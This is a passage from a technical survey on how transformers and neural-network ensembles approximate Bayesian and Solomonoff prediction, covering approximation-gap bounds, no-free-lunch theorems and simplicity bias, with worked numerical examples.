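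The training target also differed slightly from M. Some programs stop printing before 256 symbols, and Grau-Moya and colleagues ignored the missing symbols when scoring the network, so the target was a normalised mixture over programs of limited length and running time. This mixture approaches the normalised M as those limits rise. A network that imitated this mixture by running the programs directly would need roughly as many layers as the programs have steps, unless it found shortcuts.

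Networks trained on the program outputs also predicted other data better than uniform guessing. The transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs to the context trees. The networks learned some reusable patterns, but these results don't show that they became general predictors, because the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small and uniform guessing is easy to beat.

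The networks failed most clearly on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained them on sequences of at most 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of 1,024. The transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, on all three kinds of data and at every size, and were often ten times worse than those of the other networks. LSTMs did best. CTW works at any length. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is the way transformers number the positions in a sequence, since positions beyond 256 never occurred in training. The derivation doesn't cover such inputs, because they contribute nothing to the training loss, so a network's predictions on them depend on its design.

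### How close transformers come to the Bayesian answer

Matching CTW requires tracking each context separately. In many environments, though, observations in one context are also evidence about others. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested transformers on such environments and measured, in bits, the gap between their predictions and the exact mixture's.

One of their environments has 16 tokens, each standing for a pair of hidden symbols. One symbol has two possible values, the other has eight, and each follows its own random pattern. The assignment of tokens to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer it each time. The table gives the extra loss per token after 1,024 tokens, compared with a predictor that has complete information about the sequence's source.

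| Predictor | Extra loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian mixture | 0.038 |
| Transformers with eight layers | 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Transformers with two layers | 0.134 and 0.143 |

The small networks did not benefit from the hidden structure, while the large ones used it almost perfectly. The large networks also had more training, so the difference could be due to size, training, or both.

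Feder and Urbanke then used the mixture to predict how networks would fail. They trained transformers on a similar environment with 64 tokens, in which the assignment of tokens to pairs never changed, and then secretly shuffled the tokens. The exact mixture cannot recover from this, because none of its members describes the shuffled data. The predicted lasting extra loss was about 2.24 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.30 bits for the mixture and 2.31 for the transformer. The network had evidently learned this particular mixture, including its inability to adapt to the shuffle. A predictor that made no assumption about pairs would eventually have adapted.

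Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that such agreement does not show how the network arrives at its predictions. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied a case in which the method can be identified. In their data, each new token depends on one of the last few tokens, chosen at random. For example, it might depend on the previous token with probability 70% and on the one before it with probability 30%. These probabilities differ from sequence to sequence, and their exact Bayesian estimate has no simple formula.

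D'Angelo and Flammarion show that a three-layer transformer can approximate this estimate. The first layer computes how likely each position was to have produced each past token. The second adds up these probabilities over the sequence, and the third turns the totals into shares by taking exponentials and rescaling. Together, the layers carry out one step of a standard optimisation method that starts from equal shares, and its exponential weights resemble those used to combine expert advice. Networks trained from scratch behaved much like this construction, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of the method. A network can therefore closely approximate a mixture's predictions with little computation, without carrying out Bayes' rule.

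Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that comparing predictions can hide differences in the beliefs behind them. For example, a forecaster who is sure that a coin is fair and one who thinks its bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 both give a probability of 0.5 that the next flip is a 1. After a 1, the first stays at 0.5 and the second moves to 0.82. To reveal such differences, Aswadi and colleagues have a network continue a sequence many times using its own predictions, and record the share of 1s in each completed sequence. When a network trained on coins of every bias had seen 5 ones and 27 zeros, the spread of these shares closely followed the belief about the bias that Bayes' rule prescribes.

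### When there are too few training environments

The mixture that a network learns depends on the environments in its training data. Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two coins, which produce a 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.8. After 60 ones and 40 zeros, the mixture of these two puts almost all its weight on the 0.8 coin, so it gives another 1 a probability of 0.80. If the coins' biases had been drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the mixture would give 0.60.

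Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on each kind of data, and each network's predictions matched the correct mixture closely. On sequences from the two coins, the network trained on just those coins had a total loss over 256 symbols that was 2.293 bits lower than the other network's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the exact mixtures. But a network trained on only two coins will keep predicting a third one badly, however long the sequence.

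Transformers trained on finitely many coins do not always have this problem, even though the mixture over exactly the training environments always has the lowest expected training loss. Aswadi and colleagues reproduce two earlier findings, using linear regression, Markov chains and coin-like draws with several possible outcomes. The first is that a transformer trained on few environments memorises them and predicts like the mixture over just those, while one trained on more than a certain number predicts like the mixture over the whole family from which they came. The second is that, for numbers in between, the transformer first predicts as if any member of the family were possible, then with further training falls back on the environments it has memorised.

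A network that generalises to the whole family departs from the Bayesian answer for its training data, but this is useful because it can then handle environments absent from that data. The derivation cannot explain this generalisation, because it shows only where the minimum lies. The explanation must involve the network's design and how training proceeds, including any preference for simple functions that networks have before training.

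### Do language models approximate M?

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), Young and Witbrock set out three hypotheses to investigate. These are that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction (prediction with M) when they run, that they do so more closely than other predictors, and that the usual training procedure also approximates it. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Wan and Mei argue formally that predicting the next token is an approximate form of Solomonoff induction.

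The derivation offers some support. Novels, computer code and mathematical proofs come from very different processes, so a model with the lowest possible loss on all of them would have to average over a wide range of processes. Genewein and colleagues therefore regard training on varied text as training on a "highly biased but approximately universal distribution." The argument depends mostly on how close to universal that distribution is. A universal mixture gives every computable environment a positive weight, and they accept that even vast collections of human text do not cover the outputs of all programs. The derivation also requires environments drawn from a prior, and it is unclear how to divide the text of the internet into such environments.

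Young has since raised a further objection in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. M predicts a single sequence, but a language model learns from a collection of separate documents. Joining the documents into one sequence adds information, such as their order. Young's alternative starts with weights on all universal machines and updates them after each document. Its average excess error per document shrinks to zero as the collection grows. This is a better description of what training should achieve, but it does not show that actual training achieves this.

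The experiments on synthetic data show only that transformers can learn mixtures over coins, context trees and paired symbols when the training data come from exactly those mixtures. These classes are all tiny compared with the class M mixes over, and none contains the short program that prints the whole numbers in binary. The proofs are similarly limited, since Bayesian guarantees proved under particular statistical assumptions do not automatically carry over to general language models, as Chedid (2026) notes in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*.

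Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed patches of images to 48.0% of their original size and recorded speech to 21.0%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the patches to 61.7%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Much smaller transformers trained on text made the images about twice as large. The large model had evidently learned to find patterns in kinds of data it wasn't trained on. But these figures exclude the size of the model. If its parameters were included, one gigabyte of images would take up about 140 gigabytes.

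*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that such results are "compatible with, but not diagnostic of" Solomonoff induction. Any sufficiently general predictor should exploit visible statistical patterns, whether or not it weights programs by their length. This objection is sound, and a more informative test would use sequences that a short program can generate but in which a simpler method could find no statistical pattern, such as the whole numbers written one after another in binary.

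Another test checks whether a model is consistent with any Bayesian mixture. When the order of the data does not matter, as with coin flips, a Bayesian forecaster's prediction should not change on average when she sees one more symbol. After 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the three-coin mixture gives a probability of 0.770 that the next symbol is 1. If a 1 follows, this rises to 0.816, and if a 0 follows, it falls to 0.616. The average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of seeing a 1 or a 0, is again 0.770. According to Genewein and colleagues, Falck and colleagues tested leading language models for this property in 2024 and found systematic violations.

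Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the training loss, which real networks do not reach. That is correct, but if every departure from Bayesian behaviour counts as part of the approximation gap, the claim that language models approximate M depends entirely on how large the gap is. The gap cannot be zero, since a trained network is computable and Putnam's procedure therefore yields a sequence that it never learns to predict. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, because that would require calculating M, but Genewein and colleagues judge that it is still large. Feder and Urbanke could state in advance how many bits their networks should lose because they had chosen the prior, but nobody knows the prior for the text that language models learn from.

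## How much accuracy an approximate ensemble loses

A predictor that imitates a Bayesian mixture rarely matches it exactly. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng study how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds when the imitation is slightly inaccurate. In a rare environment, the predictor's error can be hundreds of times larger than the mixture's, even if their average errors over all environments are nearly the same.

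### The approximation gap

Let ξ be the exact mixture, with starting weights that sum to 1, and let ρ be the predictor that approximates it. The approximation gap η is again the expected extra log loss of ρ, in bits, over a whole sequence drawn from ξ. Li and Teng measure the gap on such sequences because training loss is measured on them too, so a network whose expected training loss is 0.01 bits above the lowest possible has a gap of 0.01 bits.

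A gap of 0.01 bits is very small because it is the total over the whole sequence. After 1,024 tokens, Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer transformers lost about 0.002 bits per token more than the exact mixture. If the difference were the same at every position, the total would be about 2 bits.

Li and Teng assume a small gap and do not show which networks achieve it. Limited memory can make a small gap impossible. Suppose the first symbol is a fair coin flip and the second repeats it. A predictor that has lost the first symbol by the time it predicts the second has a gap of at least 1 bit, however long it trains. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculates the minimum gap for any fixed rule about what to forget.

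Suwandi also shows that no single computable predictor ρ can keep the gap bounded at all lengths if the mixture includes every computable sequence. Putnam's procedure produces a computable sequence on which ρ never gives the next symbol a probability above 5/8. If that sequence has weight w in the mixture, the gap after n symbols is at least 0.678wn − 1 bits. But if ρ takes a million bits to describe, w may be as small as about 2^(−1,000,000), and the bound then grows too slowly to rule out a small gap at any length that matters in practice.

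The theorems also require measures that lose no probability. Li and Teng therefore use a normalised mixture of all the measures that a machine fed coin flips can generate. Suwandi notes that the proofs do not automatically cover M, which does lose probability.

### The limit for one environment

Write S(μ, ρ) for the expected total squared error of ρ's predictions on sequences from μ. If μ has weight w, Solomonoff's argument limits the exact mixture's error to (ln 2) log₂(1/w), which is 13.9 for w = 2^(−20). For an approximate predictor with gap η, Li and Teng prove

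S(μ, ρ) ≤ 1.097 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

With η = 0.01 and w = 2^(−20), the first term in the brackets is 20 and the second is 10,486, so the limit is about 11,500.

The division by w comes from dominance. Since ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x), the environment μ can produce a particular beginning up to 1/w times as often as the mixture does. A bad prediction after that beginning hardly affects the training loss, but it can matter 1/w times as much in μ. The squared differences between ρ's predictions and ξ's add up to at most (ln 2)η on sequences from the mixture, and therefore to at most (ln 2)η/w, or 7,268, on sequences from μ.

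To bound ρ's error from this, we can treat the square root of a total squared error as a distance. The distance from μ to ρ is at most the distance from μ to ξ plus the distance from ξ to ρ. Here that sum is √13.9 + √7,268, or about 89, so the total squared error is at most about 7,900. This limit is somewhat better than 11,500 and follows from another of Li and Teng's theorems, on changed test distributions.

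Suwandi points out that the squared error of one prediction is never more than 2, so even the worst predictions would stay within a limit of 7,900 on sequences shorter than about 4,000 symbols. With a gap of 2 bits instead of 0.01, the limit rises to about 1.5 million, and even the worst predictions would stay within it on sequences shorter than about 730,000 symbols.

### Errors after a rare beginning

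Li and Teng show that the η/w term is unavoidable by constructing a predictor that fails in this way. Suppose an environment always prints the same sequence, which begins with y, and the mixture gives y a probability of 2^(−20), equal to the environment's weight. Then no other environment in the mixture can produce y, so once y has appeared, the exact mixture predicts the rest of the sequence perfectly.

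Let ρ make the same predictions as the mixture except at the 10,485 steps that follow y in this sequence, where it gives both symbols a probability of ½. Each changed prediction adds at most 1 bit of loss. Sequences from the mixture reach these steps with a probability of at most 2^(−20), so the changes add at most 10,485 × 2^(−20) bits to the gap, which is just under 0.01. In the environment itself, y always appears, and at each of these steps the correct symbol has probability 1 and the other 0. Each changed prediction therefore has a squared error of ¼ + ¼, and the total is about 5,240.

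In a universal mixture, other environments can usually produce y too, so the mixture gives y a higher probability than the environment's weight. The construction still works, up to a constant factor, if y consists of m 1s, a 0 and then m symbols that no short program can produce. The number of 1s before the first 0 determines the length of y, so no string of this form is the beginning of another. Li and Teng use this to prove that the mixture's probability for y is at most a constant times 2^(−K(y)), which is roughly the weight of the environment that prints y and then 0s forever. There are infinitely many such environments, and in each of them some predictor with gap η has a total squared error of at least a constant times η × 2^(K(μ)).

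The predictor in this proof copies a universal mixture almost everywhere, so it need not be computable. Suwandi shows that computable predictors can fail just as badly, up to a constant. For any one of these environments and a suitable finite length, a table of fractions can replace the mixture's probabilities. The table may be enormous, so the result leaves open whether limits on running time or program length would reduce the penalty.

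### Why the average barely changes

Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the excess error is at most (ln 2)η, or 0.007 for η = 0.01. This follows from an exact formula:

E[S(μ, ρ)] = E[S(μ, ξ)] + S(ξ, ρ)

Here E is the average over environments μ, weighted by the prior. The last term is the total squared difference between the predictions of ρ and ξ on sequences from the mixture.

The proof applies Krogh and Vedelsby's formula for ensembles at every step, with ρ's prediction in place of the true value. For example, after 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the mixture of the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 predictors gives a probability of 0.77 that the next bit is 1. The average squared distance from this prediction to those of the three members, using their current weights, is 0.0354. If ρ predicts 0.70, the average squared distance from ρ's prediction to theirs is 0.0403, which is larger by the square of 0.07,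 the gap between ρ's prediction and the mixture's.

In this example, ρ is closer to the truth than the mixture is if the environment is the 0.5 coin, and further from it if the environment is the 0.9 coin. An approximation can therefore predict better than the mixture in some environments, but never on average.

The two results are consistent because a rare environment contributes little to the average. An extra error of 5,240 in an environment with weight 2^(−20) adds only 0.005 to the average. Environments in which the predictions of ρ and ξ differ by an expected total squared difference of 1 or more together hold at most 0.7% of the prior, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.007. Averaging the separate limits would not give this bound on the average, because each environment would contribute about η and there are infinitely many of them.

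The same formula holds for Kullback-Leibler divergence, where the average excess is η itself, but it fails for the Hellinger distance. Suppose the data are all 1s with probability 3/4 and all 0s with probability 1/4. The mixture assigns probability 0.75 to the first symbol being 1, but assigning 0.9 would minimize the average squared Hellinger distance. Li and Teng show that a small gap η can then raise the average by an amount proportional to √η, which is much more than η.

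### Which errors training leaves

The rare-beginning predictor is artificial, but training also tends to leave errors in rare tasks. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. They prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is its task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature reduces that task's error. In their main setting, a task's jth feature reduces error 1/j² as much as its first. If one task is 100 times rarer than another, its first feature therefore has the same utility as the common task's tenth. A network with room for only nine features would use them all for the common task.

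Their trained networks followed this pattern. When a rare task appeared in the training data, a narrow network learned a little about it, then lost that as training on the common tasks resumed. Wider networks kept what they had learned until the next example. Huang and colleagues found the same when they added new tasks at controlled frequencies to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

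These experiments did not measure η, so they can't test Li and Teng's formula. They do suggest that when a network is too small, its gap is disproportionately large in rare environments. A test that averages over the training distribution would hardly reveal this.

### When the test environments differ

The average result assumes that the test environments come from the same prior as the training environments. Li and Teng also allow a different test prior, provided it gives no environment more than C times its training weight. Let ξ′ be the exact mixture under the test prior. The average excess error of ρ over ξ′ is then at most

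(ln 2) × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

One way to change the prior is to test only on some family of environments. If the family has 1% of the probability under the training prior, each member becomes 100 times more probable, so C = 100. The table gives the limits for η = 0.01.

| Test environments | C | Limit on average excess squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training prior | 1 | 0.007 |
| A family with 10% of the prior | 10 | 3.2 |
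| A family with 1% | 100 | 8.9 |
| A family with 0.01% | 10,000 | 129 |
| One environment with weight 2^(−20) | 1,048,576 | 7,900 |

The baseline is a mixture restricted to the family, which has no other kinds of environment to rule out. For the 1% family, 4.6 of the 8.9 would remain even if η were zero, because the full mixture first has to learn that the sequence comes from that family. For rarer families, the approximation accounts for most of the limit. The theorem controls only the average within the family, so predictions can still be much worse for an unusual member. For an environment absent from the training prior, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

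One remedy is to train more on the family that matters. If it makes up 10% of the training sequences instead of 1%, its limit falls from 8.9 to 3.2, while the limit for the original distribution rises from 0.007 to 0.17. At 50%, both limits are 0.9. These figures assume that training still achieves a gap of 0.01 on each new mixture, which the theorem does not guarantee. Li and Teng apply the same calculation to fine-tuning with replay, which mixes old data into training on a new task so that the model forgets less.

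One can also control the gap within each family separately. A family with its own gap of 0.01 has an average excess of at most 0.007 over its own mixture, however rare the family is. This requires labels for the families during training but not afterwards. Without labels, one can train on a higher power of the log loss, which penalises very bad predictions more heavily. Squaring the loss changes the η/w term to √(η/w), but the gap is then an excess in squared log loss, and the limit gains a term that grows with log n.

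If a forecaster's actions affect what she observes, rare actions cause a similar problem. Suwandi proves that if an action appears in 1% of training cases and the forecaster always takes it, the η/w term can grow by a further factor of 100. This factor multiplies the one from the environment's rarity only if earlier observations have already revealed the environment, because before then the environment's rarity adds nothing.

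### The universal machine matters more

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that, for exact prediction, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. For approximate prediction, the effect can be much larger, because an environment's weight can differ by a factor of up to 4^c between machines whose complexities differ by at most c bits. Suppose c = 10, and a network has learned the mixture for one machine with a gap of 0.01. If we test it on environments drawn from the other machine's prior, C is 4^10 = 2^20, and the limit on its average excess error is again about 7,900, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture. The limit still does not depend on the length of the sequence, but it now grows exponentially with c instead of linearly.

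This is only an upper limit, and two natural machines may agree on most of the environments that matter. Still, someone who trains a network on random programs cannot dismiss the choice of programming language as a small constant.

### Learning from finitely many sequences

So far η has been a property of the finished predictor. Li and Teng also consider a predictor trained on m sequences of n symbols. They split its gap into parts, including the gap of the best predictor the network could represent and the amount by which the trained predictor's loss on the training sequences exceeds the lowest possible. The probability that the total gap exceeds the sum of these two parts by any fixed margin shrinks exponentially as m grows.

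The expected gap can nevertheless be infinite. Suppose the data are fair coin flips, and training must choose between a predictor that always assigns probability 1 to 0 and one that always assigns probability ¼ to 1. If all m training flips come up 0, training chooses the first predictor, whose log loss becomes infinite as soon as a 1 appears. With 20 flips this happens in only about one in a million trainings, but that is enough to make the average loss infinite.

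Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the gap in squared error, which cannot exceed 2 per symbol. The expected gap is then at most the sum of the two parts plus a term that shrinks exponentially with m. Their other theorems still hold with slightly different constants.

The exponential rate is much less useful than it sounds, because the proof relies on every possible string appearing in the training data about as often as its probability implies. There are 2^256 binary strings of 256 symbols, so if all of them are possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(−256). The proof's formula then gives a guarantee only with more than 10^154 training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks learned to match context tree weighting from 64 million, so they must have generalised to sequences they had not seen, and the theorem does not explain how. The theorem also covers only test sequences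 of the same length as the training sequences, so it does not address the transformers' failure beyond symbol 256.

### How far dominance can weaken

A small average gap allows an approximate predictor to fail badly on rare strings. A weaker form of dominance rules this out by limiting the loss on every string. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, study predictors that satisfy

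ρ(x) ≥ cₙ μ(x) for every string x of n symbols

where the fraction cₙ may shrink as n grows. The regret against μ after n symbols is then at most log₂(1/cₙ) bits.

Computable predictors can have this property for useful classes of environments. Laplace asked how probable another sunrise is if the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years. After k 1s in n symbols, his rule predicts that the next symbol is 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule dominates every biased coin with cₙ = 1/(n + 1), the largest fraction that works. Over 5,000 years of sunrises, or about 1.8 million 1s in a row, its total loss is 20.8 bits.

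How fast cₙ may shrink depends on what counts as successful prediction. The expected extra loss per symbol approaches zero if cₙ shrinks more slowly than exponentially. If cₙ = 2^(−√n), for example, the regret after a million symbols is at most 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per symbol. Exponential shrinkage is too fast, as a fair coin shows. It dominates every measure on binary sequences with cₙ = 2^(−n), but it gives each symbol probability 1/2 regardless of what came before.

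Ryabko and Hutter also prove that the average error approaches zero with probability 1, and not just in expectation, if the sum of (log₂(1/cₙ))²/n² over all n is finite. Laplace's rule meets this condition, but cₙ = 2^(−√n) narrowly fails it, because the terms become 1/n, whose sum is infinite. They left open whether the condition is necessary.

If cₙ approaches zero, however slowly, dominance no longer guarantees that the error at each step approaches zero, because some predictor satisfies the inequality and still keeps making large errors. Suppose the data are all 1s, and ρ gives each 1 probability 1 except at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it gives ½. After a million symbols, cₙ is still 1/64 and ρ has lost only 6 bits, but its error at the next such step will be as large as at the first.

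Adding a member to an ensemble can also make individual predictions much worse. On the same data, suppose ρ gives the nth 1 a probability of n/(n + 1). A second predictor gives every 1 a probability of 1, except at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, where the probability is only 1/√n. A mixture that starts with equal weights on the two shifts almost all its weight to the second predictor, which is usually better. At step 65,536, the mixture therefore gives the 1 a probability of about 0.006, while ρ gives it 0.99998. The mixture's total loss still never exceeds ρ's by more than 1 bit, because the mixture gains on ρ during the long runs between these failures.

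## Why limited ensembles suit the environments they meet

A limited ensemble can predict well in an environment that it does not contain. Suppose μ generates the data and the ensemble has a member ν with starting weight w. By dominance, the mixture ξ satisfies

E[log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ E[log₂(μ(x)/ν(x))] + log₂(1/w)

The left side is the mixture's expected extra log loss over the true probabilities, and the first term on the right is the same quantity for ν. If the environment produces 1s independently with probability 0.70 and ν always assigns 0.69, ν's expected extra loss over 10,000 symbols is about 3.4 bits. If ν has a starting weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's expected extra loss is at most 13.4 bits. The other members may use nearly all the computation without changing this limit. The ensemble needs only one member that assigns probabilities close to the environment's and has a reasonable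 weight, but the mathematics does not guarantee that it has one.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

In 1996, David Wolpert proved that every learning method has the same average accuracy on unseen examples, 50%, if the average gives equal weight to every possible two-class problem. Likewise, among all binary sequences of a given length that share the same beginning, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so every rule for guessing the next symbol is right half the time on average. Under log loss, confident predictions do worse on average than giving each symbol a probability of one half. Always giving a 1 the probability 0.9 has an average loss of 1.74 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for one half.

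Another no-free-lunch theorem makes no assumption about how common each problem is. According to this theorem, every learner has some task on which it very probably does badly while another learner is perfectly accurate. Like Putnam's argument, this proves that failures exist but not that they are common in practice.

Wolpert's equal weights amount to assuming that fair coin flips generate the data, so that the past contains no information about the future. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues object in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that this assumption puts almost all the weight on data with no pattern. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings have a description at least k bits shorter than themselves, so at most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits.

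They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If n labels from two classes are random, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has an average log loss of at least

1 − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)/n bits

where c is a small constant. With a million labels, no classifier that fits into 10,000 bits is likely to do better than about 0.99 bits per label, even if someone chooses it after seeing the labels. Otherwise, the classifier and an arithmetic code together would compress random data.

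The same reasoning can show that real labels are not random. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data and on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then compressed the networks and added up the bits needed to encode the program code, the parameters, and the labels given the network's predictions. For the images and most of the tables, the total was well below the number of bits needed to write out the labels directly. If the labels were random, the probability of saving 1,000 bits would be at most about 2^(−999).

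This refutes the equal-weight assumption for these data sets, but a short description does not guarantee that data are predictable in practice. The output of a pseudorandom generator also has a short description, but no efficient predictor can use that description to predict the output. A limited ensemble predicts well only in environments with patterns that its members can find quickly.

### Why observed sequences might be simple

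Hay argues that the sequences people can observe may have short descriptions because they all come from the same universe. His example is an uncompressed film of about 10¹² bits. A computer with unlimited time and memory could simulate the universe from the laws of physics and find the film there. The program might contain the film's first 10⁹ bits and search the simulation for the first string of 10¹² bits that begins with them. Its length would be about a thousandth of the film's, plus the bits needed for the laws and the search procedure. Alternatively, the program could specify the nth film in human history. This would take few bits for n itself, though the instructions for recognising human films might take many.

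Hay presents these methods as speculative and says that the lengths of the programs are hard to estimate. The universe may have a short description even though parts of it do not, just as a short program can list all the whole numbers although most large numbers have no short description. Specifying one part can therefore add a lot to the program's length. If the laws involve chance, the program must also specify the outcomes of chance events or search through all the possibilities.

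Even if Hay is right, his argument supports M much more than it supports the ensembles people run, because no practical ensemble has a member that simulates the universe. Ordinary film compression works because neighbouring points and successive frames usually look alike. Limited ensembles depend on such local, quickly computable regularities, and a simple set of physical laws does not by itself guarantee them.

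### Whether neural networks prefer simple patterns

Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks suit many kinds of data because the networks and the data share a bias towards low complexity. Part of their evidence is a limit on how much a model's test error can exceed its training error. Give each model a weight w before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model then satisfies

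test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. If w is 2^(−K), where K is the length of the model's description, then models with short descriptions have the strongest guarantees. For a description of 1,000 bits, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the test error exceeds the training error by at most 8.4 percentage points.

They applied this limit to convolutional networks, which are designed for images and treat neighbouring pixels as related. They gave the networks tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, with each column turned into a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well, and the limit, calculated from their compressed size, accounted for most of their performance. This shows that training found models with short descriptions, although the limit does not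 explain why.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on number sequences generated by small formulas. The formulas combined the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

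GPT-3 may have learned this preference from its training text, so they also tested GPT-2 networks with random parameters. These untrained networks generated simple sequences more often than a fair coin would, and trained ones did so even more often. In the main test, however, a ten-symbol sequence was "simple" if it repeated a short pattern, and a tendency to repeat is much narrower than a preference for short programs.

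Goldblum and colleagues infer that a broad class of models with a mild preference for simple ones can replace many specialised methods. They illustrate this with an ensemble of two image networks, GoogLeNet and the larger ViT. GoogLeNet does better on small data sets, and ViT does better on large ones. The ensemble mixes their outputs, with a penalty that grows with ViT's share. It performed well on both small and large data sets without anyone choosing between the networks by hand.

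People also make ensembles fit their environments by testing many candidates and keeping those that work. This selection needs surprisingly little data. Suppose someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 examples withheld from training. If each model has weight 10^(−8), the formula above limits the gap between the chosen model's error on those examples and its error on new ones to 2.4 percentage points, with 99% probability. (Goldblum and colleagues give 3.4, but their formula yields 2.4.) The limit assumes that new examples come from the same source. Selection probably explains much of why the ensembles in everyday use suit their environments, since people discard the ones that fail.

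### How strong the preference has to be

The best evidence that a bias towards simplicity helps a network generalise comes from an experiment that varied the strength of the bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which assign 0 or 1 to each string of bits. With seven input bits there are 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions.

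Setting a network's parameters at random gives each function some probability of being the one the network computes. These probabilities act like the starting weights of an enormous ensemble. Mingard and colleagues estimated them by drawing random parameters 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units. They measured a function's complexity by how well a Lempel-Ziv method compresses the list of its 128 outputs. Simple functions were far more probable than complex ones.

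Increasing the spread of the random parameters weakened this preference. Mingard and colleagues compared spreads of 1 and 8 by training networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then testing them on the other 64. When the function to be learned was simple, the networks with the smaller spread made far fewer errors on the test inputs. When it was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. For comparison, they chose a function at random from the 2⁶⁴ that fit the training data. It did no better than guessing on the test inputs, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

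Networks with the larger spread were still strongly biased toward simple functions, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This bias was too weak because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions that are 100 bits more complex have about 1,000 times as much total probability. The learner then usually finds a complicated function that fits the training data by chance.

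Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1 and m = 64, that is about 0.1%. They multiplied this probability by the starting probability of each level of complexity, and the result roughly matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks found. Training a network therefore resembled drawing one member from an ensemble after updating its weights.

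Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. Networks with a larger spread or more layers made more errors on new images. For the digits, the advantage of the simplicity-biased networks shrank when 25% or 50% of the training labels were wrong. These experiments are weaker evidence, because the full calculation was impossible and changing the spread may affect more than the preference for simplicity. The researchers also could not make this preference much stronger than normal, so they could not show directly where it becomes harmful.

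### When the simple pattern is the wrong one

A later experiment suggests that whether simplicity helps depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses MDL to model network training as selecting the predictor with the shortest total description. Suppose a simple predictor takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.10 bits per label more than necessary, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and uses 0.01 more. The simple predictor has the shorter total for fewer than 10,000 labels, and the complex one does for more.

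In photographs of birds, water in the background may be a simple but unreliable sign of a water bird. With little data, a preference for simplicity favours the background over the bird's shape. More data can correct this, but it can also lead a network to rely on a complicated clue that works only where the photographs were taken.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The networks had to tell whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the images also had a colour and a small watermark that sometimes helped predict the answer. As the amount of training data changed, the networks switched between these features in the same way as the predictor with the shortest total description.

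Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, also report a link between training and simplicity, for networks whose parameters take only two values. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines how the role of the bias differs between kinds of image task, without assuming that it always helps. As the example of the birds shows, a preference for simplicity is useful only if the simple patterns in the training data continue to hold where people use the predictor.

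### Whether simplicity explains anything

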